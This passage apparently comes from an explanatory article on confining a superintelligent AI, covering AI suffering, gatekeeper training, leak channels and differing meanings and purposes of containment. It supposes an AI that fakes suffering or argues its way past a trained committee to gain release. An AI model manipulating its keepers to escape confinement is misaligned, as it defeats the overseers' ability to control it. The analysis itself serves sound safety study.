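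Nobody knows whether an AI of this kind could suffer. Keepers could reduce the possible harm by pausing the AI between questions, or by storing it instead of deleting it. Some of these precautions conflict with security. For example, a thief could copy a stored AI, or a later owner could restart it.

The AI's testimony would be hard to use as evidence of suffering. An AI that suffers may beg for release, but so may one that feels nothing and has figured out that begging works. Training gatekeepers to ignore such pleas makes the container stronger, but they would also ignore a true one. The moral objection is a reason to keep the confinement short, to study AI suffering before building the AI, or not to build it, but it doesn't show that the container will leak.

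### Facts and purposes

Many of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a sealed room has a usable channel that its builders missed, whether a superintelligence could talk a trained committee into opening the door, whether anyone can define harm precisely enough for a program to check, and whether governments could make every developer keep its container closed. Experiments on weaker systems can provide some evidence, but people can't safely test the cases they care about most.

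Other disagreements come from using the same word for different things. When Alfonseca and colleagues say that a superintelligence cannot be contained, they mean that no algorithm can always tell which of its actions to allow. An engineer who says that a concrete room contains an AI means that the AI cannot get out, which could be true even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right.

The remaining disagreements are about what containment is for. A container with a 1% chance of leaking each year would very probably hold for a six-month test, but probably not for a century. Babcock and colleagues, who want a container to use as a laboratory, could reasonably call it a success, while somebody who wants a permanent guarantee would call it a failure even if they accepted the same figures.

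The two purposes cannot always stay separate. A laboratory's container can be temporary only if the tests lead to something better, such as an AI whose goals people have good reason to trust. If years of testing don't lead there, the keepers will have to shut the AI down, release it anyway, or keep it in a container meant to be temporary.
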